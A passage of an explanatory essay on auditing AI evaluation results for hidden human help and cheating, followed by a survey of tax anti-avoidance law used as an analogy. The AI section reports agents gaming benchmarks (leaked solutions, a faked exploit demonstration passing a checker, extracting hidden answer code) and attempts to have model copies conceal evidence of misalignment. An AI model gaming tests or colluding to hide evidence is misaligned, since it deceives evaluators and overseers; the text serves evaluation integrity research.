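| The full transcript of every run, including the system prompt and any text loaded from files | Whether the agent worked out its answer or read it somewhere |
| The harness code, at the exact version that ran | What the harness added, removed or retried |
| Every stored file, with its history of changes | Who or what wrote each piece of advice, and whether the writer had seen test results |
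| A log of interventions, with times and exact wording | Whether anyone helped, and whether the help came only after mistakes |
| The number of runs started, finished and discarded, with reasons | Whether the published runs are typical |

The last record is easy to omit, and readers can't work it out from the others. Fifty published transcripts look the same whether the evaluator made fifty attempts or two hundred.

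An evaluator also has to show that nobody changed the records later. One simple method is to give a dated copy to someone outside the project. Google DeepMind did this in February 2026 with its answers to First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems that mathematicians had released to test AI systems. As Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, the team lacked internal permission to publish before the deadline, so it emailed its answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the official solutions were due out. The email is good evidence that the answers did not come from those solutions, but it doesn't show how the team obtained its answers. For confidential files, an evaluator can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone edits it, and release the file later.

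### Levels, cards and percentages

Few readers will open hundreds of transcripts, so researchers have proposed shorter forms of disclosure. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, sort mathematical results into three levels of autonomy. Level H is primarily human work, C is collaboration, and A means the AI generated the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention". A second scale, from 0 to 4, grades the importance of the result, so that a trivial theorem found autonomously is not mistaken for a breakthrough. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has its own six-level scale and tells authors to report autonomy separately from capability.

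DeepMind's team rated a paper on eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry, as A2, meaning autonomous and publishable. The team's agent, Aletheia, produced all the mathematics, while people posed the questions and wrote the final text. The rating depends heavily on the word "essential", which the scheme leaves undefined. If talking to an AI merely inspires a mathematician's key idea, the result stays at level H. By the same reasoning, a result might stay at level A when a mathematician's hint inspires the AI's key idea, even though an evaluator needs to know about such a hint.

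The level also omits failed attempts. The same team ran Aletheia on 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 candidate solutions that people could mark right or wrong, only 13 answered the question Erdős had apparently meant to ask. DeepMind published those figures, but another team could label its one success "level A" without reporting its failed attempts.

Feng and colleagues also propose a human–AI interaction card, which lists in order what each person asked and what the AI produced, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. In the eigenweights card, a person asks about one family of mathematical groups, gets a correct solution, and then asks about two more families in turn. A strict reader might count dividing the problem this way as a little help, and the card at least lets them see it.

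But a card is a summary written afterwards, and it can make the work look tidier than it was. The card for a paper that generalised an Erdős problem has five neat steps, but elsewhere Feng and colleagues describe the same interaction as "too messy to replicate exactly". They suggest that authors publish at least the most important prompts and the outputs containing the AI's main insights. This isn't enough to check autonomy, because the authors decide which exchanges were important.

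Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for papers with an AI as first author, asked for percentages instead. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes four categories, from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). Authors chose one for each stage of the work: hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing. Separating the stages is useful because a person may choose the hypothesis and do nothing else. But the percentages have no unit. The nine-word hint to try induction would be far less than 5% of a long proof, so the proof's authors could truthfully have chosen category D. Authors also had a reason to exaggerate the AI's share, because the conference required an AI to lead.

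Authors reported category D at every stage for 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions, but for only 14.9% of the accepted papers. The organisers took this as a sign that better work involved more human help. But with 48 accepted papers, the gap is only about four papers, which could easily be chance. The share with mostly AI work at every stage was almost the same for complete submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

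*ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) sets out a newer checklist that asks about decisions. Its 17 core and five optional items include what instructions people gave, who made each decision, where the person disagreed with the agent, and what the person verified. An evaluator looking for strategy leakage would learn more from this than from a percentage, because the induction hint would appear as a human decision about method. The agent drafts the form from its conversation history and the authors correct it. This should catch help that people forget, as Joel Zhang seems to have forgotten one of his hints to Gemini, but it will not catch a conversation between two researchers in a corridor. Publishing the transcripts is optional.

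### First Proof's definition of an autonomous answer

First Proof instead defines an AI as having answered a question if it autonomously produces a proof that meets the usual standards of the mathematical literature. The AI must not rely "on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or on a person to help it isolate the core of the problem. The last condition is valuable because it covers nudges that contain no mathematics.

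Feng and colleagues found two gaps in the definition. First, a human reviewer might ask the AI to clarify a technical step, as reviewers of human papers often do. They thought the result could still count as autonomous if the transcript showed no mathematical input, but pointed out that it takes an expert to know which step to question. Second, the rules did not seem to stop an expert from choosing the best of many attempts, and they called this selection "a potentially huge performance advantage".

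The researchers' own result with Aletheia depended on a small amount of human selection. They pasted in the problems unchanged and did not intervene while the agent worked, but they ran two versions of it and used their own expertise to choose a preferred solution to each problem. By their count, one version solved four problems and the other five, while the chosen solutions covered six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. On that basis, Aletheia wrote six correct proofs without help, but neither version solved six problems.

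Other entrants intervened more. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and checking and formatting involved exchanges with ChatGPT. Scientific American reported that several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked about such cases, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

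For the first batch of problems, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) said only that participants should "ideally" share complete transcripts. For the second, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each entrant supplied a program that took ten problems and returned solutions within 24 hours, with no further interaction. The organisers started each program on a fresh cloud machine, and entrants had to let them publish the code, logs and outputs. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

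This is much better than any form authors fill in, because nobody with an interest in the score operates the run. But the organisers accepted only publicly available models, so the second batch could not test the companies' internal systems. Readers also still have to inspect the code for human strategy, because three of the four entries were harnesses built by academic teams.

Human ideas can also reach the system through the literature. Several solutions to one geometry problem reused phrases, terms and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. Such reuse would weaken a claim that the system devised the method, but not a claim that it can prove new theorems with access to published work.

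### How auditors search transcripts

Most evaluators cannot run every system themselves, so they have to examine records of other people's runs. Hamin and Edelman, whose centre is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviewed old evaluation logs. They used a language model to search the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case of cheating.

They searched for solution contamination, among other things. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* defines this as solving a task with information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what the agent would have in the real setting. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents repair old bugs in public software. In two instances, OpenAI's o3 looked up a later version of the code that already contained the repair. A programmer facing a new bug could not do that. On Cybench, one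 task's configuration file accidentally contained the solution, and agents found it.

The two halves of the definition usually agree. When they don't, the written claim has to determine which one matters. If an evaluator deliberately supplies expert hints that no customer would have, the agent is using the information as intended, but the result cannot support a product claim. Conversely, an agent's memory of a customer's earlier problems is realistic, but an evaluator testing first contact would not want it. The definition also covers only information that the agent obtains, so it does not clearly apply to a tool that does the hard part of the task.

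NIST adds that the evaluator's intent matters for validity, not whether the model understood it was breaking a rule. This makes auditing easier because auditors don't have to decide what the model knew.

Some evidence is visible only across several runs. One run that skips the analysis and writes down the right answer may be a lucky guess, but five such runs of the same task are hard to explain as luck. Stein and colleagues built Meerkat, the tool they used for their ForgeCode audit, to find this kind of evidence. Meerkat represents each transcript's content as a list of numbers and uses those numbers to group similar transcripts. An agent receives the groups and a plain-language description of the violation, and decides where to look. It gives each transcript a suspicion score and identifies sets of transcripts that together demonstrate a violation.

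Stein and colleagues tried Meerkat on eight collections of transcripts. Besides ForgeCode's runs, they audited about 900 successful Terminal-Bench runs from six other high-scoring entries and found one attempt to cheat, which failed. On BountyBench, a security benchmark, they found an agent that lacked the software it needed and built a fake demonstration instead. The demonstration passed the automatic checker without attacking the vulnerable program.

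The auditors confirmed these cases by hand, but nobody knows how many others Meerkat missed. Tests on transcripts with known answers gave mixed results. The researchers measured average precision, which reaches 1 if a tool ranks every transcript that contains cheating above every one that doesn't. With the model Qwen3.5 and 100 transcripts at a time, Meerkat scored 0.89 on one set of cheating examples, while a monitor that read each transcript separately scored 0.79. On another set, Meerkat scored 0.48 and the simpler monitor scored 0.52.

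The result also depended on the reasoning setting and varied between runs. In one hard test, where someone had spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking conversations, Meerkat beat chance in one run out of ten at the lowest reasoning setting and five out of ten at the highest. A single audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the records are clean.

### Penalties on Terminal-Bench and at ARC Prize

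After the incidents involving stored files, Terminal-Bench's organisers changed the rules in 2026. Submitters must now provide a transcript of every passing run. An agent checks each transcript for reward hacking, the organisers' term for a model exploiting a loophole, and submitters can challenge its findings. Cheating by the model disqualifies only that run, while cheating by the submitter removes the whole entry. The organisers decide case by case whether a removed entrant may try again. They use automatic checks to catch misconfigured entries and rely partly on the public to find other cheating by submitters.

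Requiring transcripts only for passing runs is a mistake, because an outsider then cannot compare what the agent read when it passed with what it read when it failed. The organisers also plan to publish the judge so that submitters can test their entries first. That is fair to honest submitters, but a dishonest one could keep revising an entry until the judge no longer detected the help. Stein and colleagues demonstrated this risk with their own tool. When they used their knowledge of its grouping method to add disruptive text to the transcripts, its average precision in one test fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

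ARC Prize has a more formal procedure. If it has reason to believe that someone has targeted its secret tasks or manipulated a result, it investigates. Its board then recommends what to do, with advice from an independent academic panel. The foundation can remove the result, announce publicly that it was invalid, and ban the party from future tests, permanently if necessary. A ban is a stronger deterrent than losing one entry, and the announcement helps stop people from citing a withdrawn score. But unlike Terminal-Bench's policy, ARC Prize's does not distinguish between cheating by the submitter and cheating by the model, and it provides no way to contest a finding.

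### How a ruling on suspect runs can move the headline

Even if everyone agrees on which runs are suspect, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. In June 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

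| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

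Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 70. Its score is 50% if the evaluator counts the 20 as failures and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. Leaving them out gives 62.5% (50 of 80), but this assumes that the agent would have done as well on those 20 tasks without cheating as it did on the rest. That is doubtful, because agents probably cheat more on tasks they find hard. Leaving out cheating attempts was especially damaging for METR, which lost all its data on several informative long tasks.

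The fairest solution is to close the loopholes and rerun the 20 tasks. If that is impossible, the evaluator can report that the honest score probably lies between 50% and 70%. The same method works for suspected human help. ForgeCode passed 364 of 445 runs, and 110 of those passing runs mentioned the suspect files or guidelines. Counting all 110 as failures would cut its score from 81.8% to 57.1%. That is much too harsh as a best estimate, since many of the files seem harmless, but it shows how much of the score is open to doubt.

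### What an audit can miss

Private harnesses are the most obvious obstacle. In the first batch of First Proof, Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight problems between them, while people using public models managed three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives several possible reasons for the gap, including better unreleased models, better internal harnesses, and undisclosed input from mathematicians. Google's published prompts and outputs make undisclosed input less likely in its case, but outsiders cannot rerun either company's system.

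A company can instead give an independent evaluator confidential access. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, on condition that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approved the published report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

Some help leaves no record. If a colleague suggests an approach over lunch and the developer later writes a prompt that favours it, an auditor will find only the prompt. An evaluator can ask everyone involved to sign a statement about outside advice, so that anyone hiding it would at least have to lie, but testing the frozen system on new tasks is more reliable.

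Auditors also accuse innocent entrants. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 passing runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 27 of them but also flags 2% of the honest runs. About 19 of the 46 flagged runs, or four in ten, will then be honest. A person should therefore read each flagged transcript before anyone loses a score, and the entrant should have a chance to reply.

An AI auditor may also share the agent's blind spots. Stein and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to audit ForgeCode runs that the same model had produced. It found serious problems, but if a model regards some shortcut as legitimate, another copy may well agree. Copies might even cover for each other. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

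Using an auditor model from a different company should help, though models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. The evaluator can also measure how often the auditor misses hints by planting transcripts that contain known hints among the real ones. If the auditor finds only 12 of 20 planted hints, it has probably missed some real ones too, and it may miss a larger share of help that somebody tried to hide.

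## How courts look past the form of a tax scheme

An evaluator with a complete record of the help given in a run still has to decide whether the result counts as unaided. Courts have spent about ninety years working out how to make a similar decision about tax schemes.

### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. The Monitor shares had become valuable, and she wanted the profit for herself. If United sold the shares and passed the money to her as a dividend, United would owe tax on the gain and Gregory would owe tax on the dividend.

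American law made an exception for company reorganisations. If a company moved assets to a second company, and the first company's owners controlled the second immediately afterwards, those owners could receive the second company's shares without paying tax at that point. Gregory used the exception like this:

1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Within three days, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory.
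3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, its only assets.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Gregory reported a capital gain. Her United shares had cost $350,000, and she attributed about 16% of that cost to the Monitor shares, in proportion to their share of United's assets:

$133,333.33 − $57,325.45 = $76,007.88

The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who heads the US tax authority, ignored Averill and treated the whole $133,333.33 as a dividend from United. That added $10,678.16 to her tax bill.

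Gregory won at first. The Board of Tax Appeals held in *Gregory v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1932) that Averill was a company like any other, and that Congress had not authorised the Commissioner to recognise some companies and ignore others.

On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1934) ruled against Gregory in *Helvering v. Gregory*. He accepted that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that all of Gregory's steps had really happened. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had created the exception so that people in business could divide or combine their holdings without a tax bill. Gregory's transfer had nothing to do with running either company, so it was not what Congress meant by a reorganisation.

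In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld Hand's decision. The Court set aside Gregory's wish to avoid tax, which would not have mattered in a real reorganisation, and considered only whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". Averill had lasted six days, and its only business had been to transfer a block of shares to Gregory.

The Court accepted that Averill was a valid company and that people have a legal right to avoid tax by permitted means. It held only that these events were not a reorganisation. It relied partly on the statute's wording, which covered shares distributed under "a plan of reorganization". Judges still disagree about whether *Gregory* interpreted that phrase or established a principle for the whole tax code.

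### When separate steps count as one

Gregory's plan depended on treating each step separately. Under the step transaction doctrine, which Judge Brorby (1991), in *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. United States*, traced back to her case, a court can treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. *Penrod v. Commissioner*, a 1987 judgment published by Tax Notes, describes three tests for doing so:

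- **Binding commitment:** when the parties took the first step, they were already under an obligation to take the later one.
- **End result:** the parties intended the steps from the outset as parts of one plan to reach the final result.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the first step would have been pointless without the others.

Suppose a 5% tax applies to any sale of land for more than $100,000. An owner would owe $7,500 if she sold her field for $150,000. Instead, she sells half of it for $75,000 in March and the other half to the same buyer for $75,000 in April. They planned both sales from the start but signed no contract for the second, and the buyer could have farmed either half alone.

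Under the binding commitment test, these are two sales and the owner owes nothing. The interdependence test gives the same answer, because the first half was useful without the second. Under the end result test, there is one sale for $150,000 and she owes the full $7,500. If the buyer could reach the first half only by crossing the second, the interdependence test would also treat the sales as one. The binding commitment test would do so only if the parties had committed in March to the second sale.

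The binding commitment test is the most predictable of the three and the easiest to evade, since the parties can leave the second step out of the contract. The end result test is harder to evade, but the court has to establish what the parties intended. The *Penrod* court thought the interdependence test was a variation on the end result test, because a judge often has to know what the parties wanted before deciding whether a step had a purpose of its own.

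The choice of test decided a dispute over McDonald's restaurants. In 1973 a group of franchise owners wanted cash for their restaurants, while McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. They agreed on 361,235 shares, which McDonald's would register for public sale so that the owners could sell them promptly. The merger took effect in April, and the owners sold nearly all the shares in October, although no contract obliged them to.

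In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R.* (1982), it was the taxpayer who wanted to join the steps. Treating the merger and the sale as one purchase would let McDonald's subsidiaries claim larger deductions, based on what the company had just paid for the restaurants. The Tax Court, a federal court for tax disputes, kept the steps separate because the owners had no duty to sell their shares. The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision, saving the subsidiaries $566,403. Its judges were certain that the merger would not have happened unless the owners could sell.

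The Penrod family made a similar deal with McDonald's in 1975 and sold 96,554 shares the following January. The Tax Court treated the merger and the sale as separate steps, as the family wanted. The Penrods had never asked for cash and had passed up a chance in August to have their shares registered. In October, Jack Penrod's representative had told a bank that Penrod planned to keep about $2 million worth. The court concluded that the family didn't decide to sell until after the merger. The two very similar sequences had different tax results because the sellers had different plans when they took the first step.

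### Economic substance

A court joins the steps to determine what the transaction was, and applies the economic substance doctrine to determine whether it achieved anything besides a tax saving. For decades, some federal courts applying the doctrine required both a real economic effect and a business purpose, others accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors.

Congress chose the strictest of these approaches in 2010, in section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

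- (A) It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax.
- (B) The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from those effects.

A taxpayer who meets only one of conditions A and B would lose the tax benefit. For example, a taxpayer who sincerely hoped to make money from a circular series of payments could meet condition B but fail condition A. The reverse could be true of a taxpayer who cared only about the deduction but made a real profit by accident.

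In *Patel v. Commissioner*, Judge Jones (2025) applied both conditions to Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon who had set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums they paid, and an insurer with premiums below a yearly limit ($1.2 million, later $2.2 million) owed tax only on its investment income. Patel could therefore move money from his businesses to his insurers largely untaxed.

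Over four years the businesses paid these insurers about $4.5 million. The businesses also kept their ordinary commercial insurance, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Patel's insurers paid some of the premiums into a shared pool and got much of the money back within a year. Jones held that these payments had not meaningfully changed the Patels' economic position, so the arrangement failed condition A.

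That was enough to decide the issue, but she also considered condition B. Patel had not investigated whether his businesses needed the insurers, and he had suggested the premiums himself. His assistant had asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive" (an insurer owned by its customer). The court found no substantial purpose apart from saving tax.

The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax. It doubles if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. The Patels had to pay the higher rate for two of the years. Disclosure need not include every detail, but it must be more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes", as Jones put it, quoting an earlier case.

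### Whether the doctrine is relevant at all

The two conditions apply only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". Congress did not define "relevant" but told courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if section 7701(o) did not exist. This is awkward because no earlier judgment had used the word in this way.

In *Patel* the Tax Court unanimously held that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant, as a separate question, before applying the two conditions. Otherwise the word "relevant" would have no effect. Jones decided the question by looking for precedents. In the closest one, from 1995, a company had deducted premiums that ended up with its own insurer in Bermuda, which had only $120,000 in capital and relied on the parent company's guarantee. Courts had applied the doctrine to that arrangement, so it was relevant to Patel's.

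Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, raised the question more directly in a much larger dispute. It stood to make a $2.4 billion gain by transferring a Belgian business to its British parent company. American law treats such a gain as a dividend that the seller can deduct, up to the foreign company's recorded earnings. Liberty therefore devised a four-step plan called "Project Soy". The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, and the fourth was the transfer.

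Those earnings would normally have been taxable themselves. But the tax applied only if the foreign company still had an American owner on the last day of its tax year, and Liberty sold it a few days before. Liberty then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. It admitted that the first three steps failed both conditions in section 7701(o), which left relevance as its main defence.

In April 2026, two of the three Tenth Circuit judges in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* ruled against the company. They held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code's provisions mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress", and Liberty had not argued that Congress intended this one. The judges also rejected Liberty's argument that some steps were ordinary business decisions, such as choosing a company's legal form, because they treated the four-day project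 as a single transaction. If each step were judged separately, tax advisers could protect any scheme by including an ordinary step.

Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only if the tax rule itself depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. In her view, a rule about a "loss" qualifies because a court has to know whether anyone really lost money, but a rule that lets a business choose its tax classification does not. She accused the majority of giving the government a "blank check" against transactions it disliked, and of leaving the word "relevant" with no separate meaning.

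Her second criticism fits the lower court better than the majority, because the lower court saw no need for a separate inquiry into relevance. Under the majority's test, a transaction with no economic substance can still keep its tax benefit if Congress meant to grant it, so the relevance inquiry can affect the result. Her first criticism is stronger, because judges can easily disagree about what Congress intended, and taxpayers have to plan before they know which judges will hear the case.

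The dispute remains open. In *Kadau*, which the tax litigation blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026) covered in May, the Tax Court did not develop the test because the taxpayers conceded that the doctrine was relevant. On 17 August, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), and three judges dissented, citing *Patel* in support. The Tax Court generally follows the appeal court that would hear an appeal in the case, so the test may depend on where the taxpayer is based.

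### The British cases

British courts reached a similar position without a statutory test of economic substance. In *Ramsay* (1981) a farming company that had made a taxable gain bought a ready-made scheme to create a matching loss. It acquired a second company and lent it two equal sums at 11% interest, with a right to lower the rate on one loan and raise it by the same amount on the other. It lowered the first rate to zero and raised the second to 22%, which made the second loan much more valuable.

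The farming company sold that loan at a profit, which it said was exempt from tax. It also made a nearly equal loss on its shares in the second company, and it wanted to deduct that loss from its earlier gain. Apart from the fees, it ended up with about as much money as it had started with. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, looked at the scheme as a whole and found no loss of the kind that capital gains tax was concerned with.

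For a time, *Ramsay* seemed to have created a special rule against tax avoidance. In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), Lord Brightman said that courts could disregard a step if it belonged to a prearranged series and had no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. The outcome therefore seemed to depend on why the step had been inserted.

British courts now use the formula from a Hong Kong case, *Arrowtown* (2003). Land transfers between two companies were exempt from stamp duty if one company held at least 90% of the other's issued share capital. To reach 90%, a company issued many shares that carried almost no rights. Justice Ribeiro wrote that the ultimate question was whether the statutory provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically". The new shares were valid in company law, but the court held that they were not share capital for this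 exemption.

Under Ribeiro's formula, the judge first works out what kind of transaction the rule is meant to cover, then looks at the facts without being misled by labels or by steps that cancel each other out. The rule comes first because a judge cannot tell which facts are important without knowing what the rule is for.

The House of Lords adopted the formula in *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004), and the taxpayer won. A leasing company in the Barclays group had bought a gas pipeline from Ireland's state gas company for £91.3 million and leased it back. It then claimed the deduction available to a business that buys equipment for its trade. The Irish company could not spend most of the money freely because it was on deposit to guarantee the lease payments, and the deposited money passed back to the Barclays group. The tax authority argued that the money had moved in a circle and that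 there had been no real purchase.

The judges accepted that the money had gone round in a circle. But the deduction depended on what the buyer had done, not on what the seller did with the price, and Barclays had spent money on a real pipeline for its leasing business. The judges also explained that *Ramsay* had only applied to tax statutes the purposive reading that courts already gave other statutes, and had not created a special doctrine for tax.

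*Hurstwood* (2021) had the opposite outcome. In England, whoever is entitled to possess an empty commercial building owes the local property tax on it. Some owners leased empty buildings to shell companies without assets, then let those companies go into liquidation or dissolve. The Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as Britain's highest court, accepted that the leases were legally valid. But it reasoned that the tax was meant to encourage people to bring empty buildings back into use, which the shell companies had no practical ability to do. It therefore held that the owners were still "entitled to possession" in the statute's sense, and allowed the local councils' claims to continue.

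### Why some artificial schemes survive

Under these cases, a judge must identify words in the statute, such as "reorganization" or "entitled to possession", and explain why the scheme falls outside them or, if the words impose a tax charge, why it falls within them. If a purposive reading favours the taxpayer, the taxpayer keeps the benefit, even if the scheme is artificial or the judge dislikes it. A court needs a general anti-avoidance statute to go further.

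American courts have also allowed some very deliberate tax planning. In *Granite Trust* (1956), which Brorby discusses, a company wanted to deduct a loss on winding up a subsidiary. The code barred the deduction if the company met certain conditions, so the company deliberately failed one by selling twenty of its shares in the subsidiary and giving two to charity. The court allowed the deduction because the sales were real. If a buyer had gone bankrupt the next day, the shares would have gone to the buyer's creditors.

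*Summa Holdings* (2017) is more controversial. Congress had created a special type of export company that could receive income without doing anything, and a retirement account whose investments could grow tax-free. One family put the first inside the second. The appeal court allowed this because the tax code permitted it, even though Congress might never have considered the combination. The *Liberty Global* majority said the arrangement was acceptable because Congress had expressly authorised companies with no economic substance. Eid read the case as protecting any combination of permitted steps, even if Congress had not foreseen the result. Her reading is closer to *Summa Holdings*, but a court that accepted it generally would struggle to stop schemes like Project Soy.

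### The taxpayer's purpose and the statute's purpose

Courts in these cases use "purpose" to mean either the taxpayer's reason for doing something or what the legislature meant a rule to achieve.

| Test | What the court has to establish | Does a wish to avoid tax count against the taxpayer? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Whether the parties had to take the later step | No |
| End result | Whether they planned the steps together | Not by itself |
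| Mutual interdependence | Whether the first step had any point alone | No |
| Economic substance, condition A | Whether the taxpayer's economic position changed | No |
| Economic substance, condition B | Why the taxpayer did it | Yes, if there was no other substantial purpose |
| *Gregory* and the *Ramsay* line | What the rule is for, and whether these facts fit it | No, unless the rule itself depends on motive |

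The difference matters most when a government uses tax to change behaviour. Suppose a clean-energy plant costs $100 million, will bring in $95 million, and earns its owner a $10 million tax credit. Without the credit the project would lose $5 million, so the owner builds the plant only for the credit. Congress created the credit to get people to build plants they would not otherwise have built, but a court that looked only at the owner's reasons would find no substantial purpose apart from tax and would deny the credit. The relevance question in section 7701(o) lets an American court consider Congress's aim before it reaches condition B.

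Even someone who leased an empty building to a shell company for reasons unrelated to tax could be liable under *Hurstwood*, because the shell company would be just as unable to bring the building back into use.

The two kinds of purpose also require different evidence. Patel's emails and premium payments showed his purpose, and more documents of that sort can settle a doubtful case. Such documents may not help if the disagreement is about the statute. Nobody disputed what Evelyn Gregory had done or why, but the Board of Tax Appeals and the courts disagreed about what "reorganization" meant.

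## How general anti-avoidance statutes divide the question into steps

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statute that denies tax advantages from arrangements that comply with the wording of tax law but defeat its purpose. A GAAR usually has one step for examining the taxpayer's purpose and a later step for examining the legislature's, whereas doctrines developed by courts can combine them.

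Canada's history shows why a legislature might want such a statute. In *Stubart* (1984), its Supreme Court refused to require that a transaction have a business purpose. Parliament was closing loopholes one at a time, and the court's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) describes why this failed. Each new rule complicated the law, sometimes opened another loophole, and came too late for deals already made. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue was $1.2 billion below the first forecasts, largely because companies had used old losses in unexpected ways. Parliament enacted its GAAR in 1988.

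Other countries already had general provisions but found them too weak. Cassidy's comparative study (2018) attributes this partly to courts that let taxpayers exploit gaps in the legislation. Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013) reports that Britain's official guidance on its rule expressly rejects older judgments that left people free to cut their tax "by any lawful means".

A typical GAAR has five parts:

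- **An advantage**, such as a smaller tax bill, a later one or a larger refund.
- **An arrangement** that produces the advantage, which may be one transaction or a series.
- **A purpose test**, which excludes ordinary business and family dealings.
- **A test of abuse**, which protects tax planning that the legislature wanted or accepted.
- **A consequence**, which sets out how the authority may recompute the tax.

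### Canada's three questions

The Supreme Court of Canada (2005) explained how these parts fit together in *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada*. Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, wanted deductions to offset its large income from leasing equipment. In December 1996 it bought trailers for $120 million, using its own money and a bank loan of about $97 million. It leased the trailers to an intermediary, which leased them back to the seller. The seller paid all its rent in advance, and the intermediary set aside an amount equal to the loan to cover its own lease payments.

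These arrangements left Canada Trustco with very little financial risk. As the owner, it could still deduct part of the trailers' cost each year, and for 1997 it claimed $31.2 million against $51.8 million of income. The court had to answer three questions:

1. **Was there a tax benefit?** A deduction plainly reduces tax. In other cases the court may need a comparison, for example between paying someone a wage and paying them an annuity. The taxpayer has to disprove the benefit.

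2. **Was there an avoidance transaction?** Under the law at the time, a transaction escaped if its primary purpose was something other than the tax benefit, such as an investment or a family arrangement. The taxpayer has to prove that purpose. If even one transaction in a series fails the test, the court goes on to the third question.

3. **Was the transaction abusive?** The court works out why the tax rules exist and whether the transaction defeated that aim. The government has to prove abuse, and if the answer is unclear the taxpayer wins.

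The judges divided the burden of proof this way because taxpayers know the facts of their own transactions, while the government is better placed to explain what Parliament intended.

Both sides accepted that Canada Trustco had obtained a tax benefit through an avoidance transaction. One of its officers had recommended the deal because the deductions could "shelter other taxable lease income". The company still won on the third question. The government argued that the trailers had really cost the company nothing, since the money had come back. But the deduction depended on "cost", which in tax law normally meant the price paid. Where Parliament wanted to take account of financial risk, it had said so expressly. British judges had allowed a similar circular deal in the Irish gas pipeline case.

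Separating the steps limited what the officer's memo could prove. The memo was strong evidence on the second question, but it could not settle the third, because a wish to save tax does not by itself make a transaction abusive.

### Finding the reason behind a rule

Canadian judges call the aim of a tax rule its "object, spirit and purpose". In *Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Minister of National Revenue* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada kept the three questions and described the third as a search for the rationale behind the words. In ordinary interpretation, a judge uses a rule's purpose to decide what its words mean. Under the GAAR, the judge has already decided that the taxpayer complied with those words, and looks for a rationale that the words may not fully express.

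*Deans Knight* shows how judges do this search. A struggling company had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, but no profits to use them against. Canadian law lets a company carry its losses forward to a profitable year. The company loses that right if someone acquires control of it and it does not continue the same or a similar business. "Control" here means owning enough shares to elect most of the board.

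A venture capital firm, Matco, arranged to get the use of the losses without acquiring control in that sense:

1. The company moved its existing assets and debts into a new parent company.
2. Matco paid nearly $3 million for a debt that it could convert into 35% of the voting shares and all the non-voting shares.
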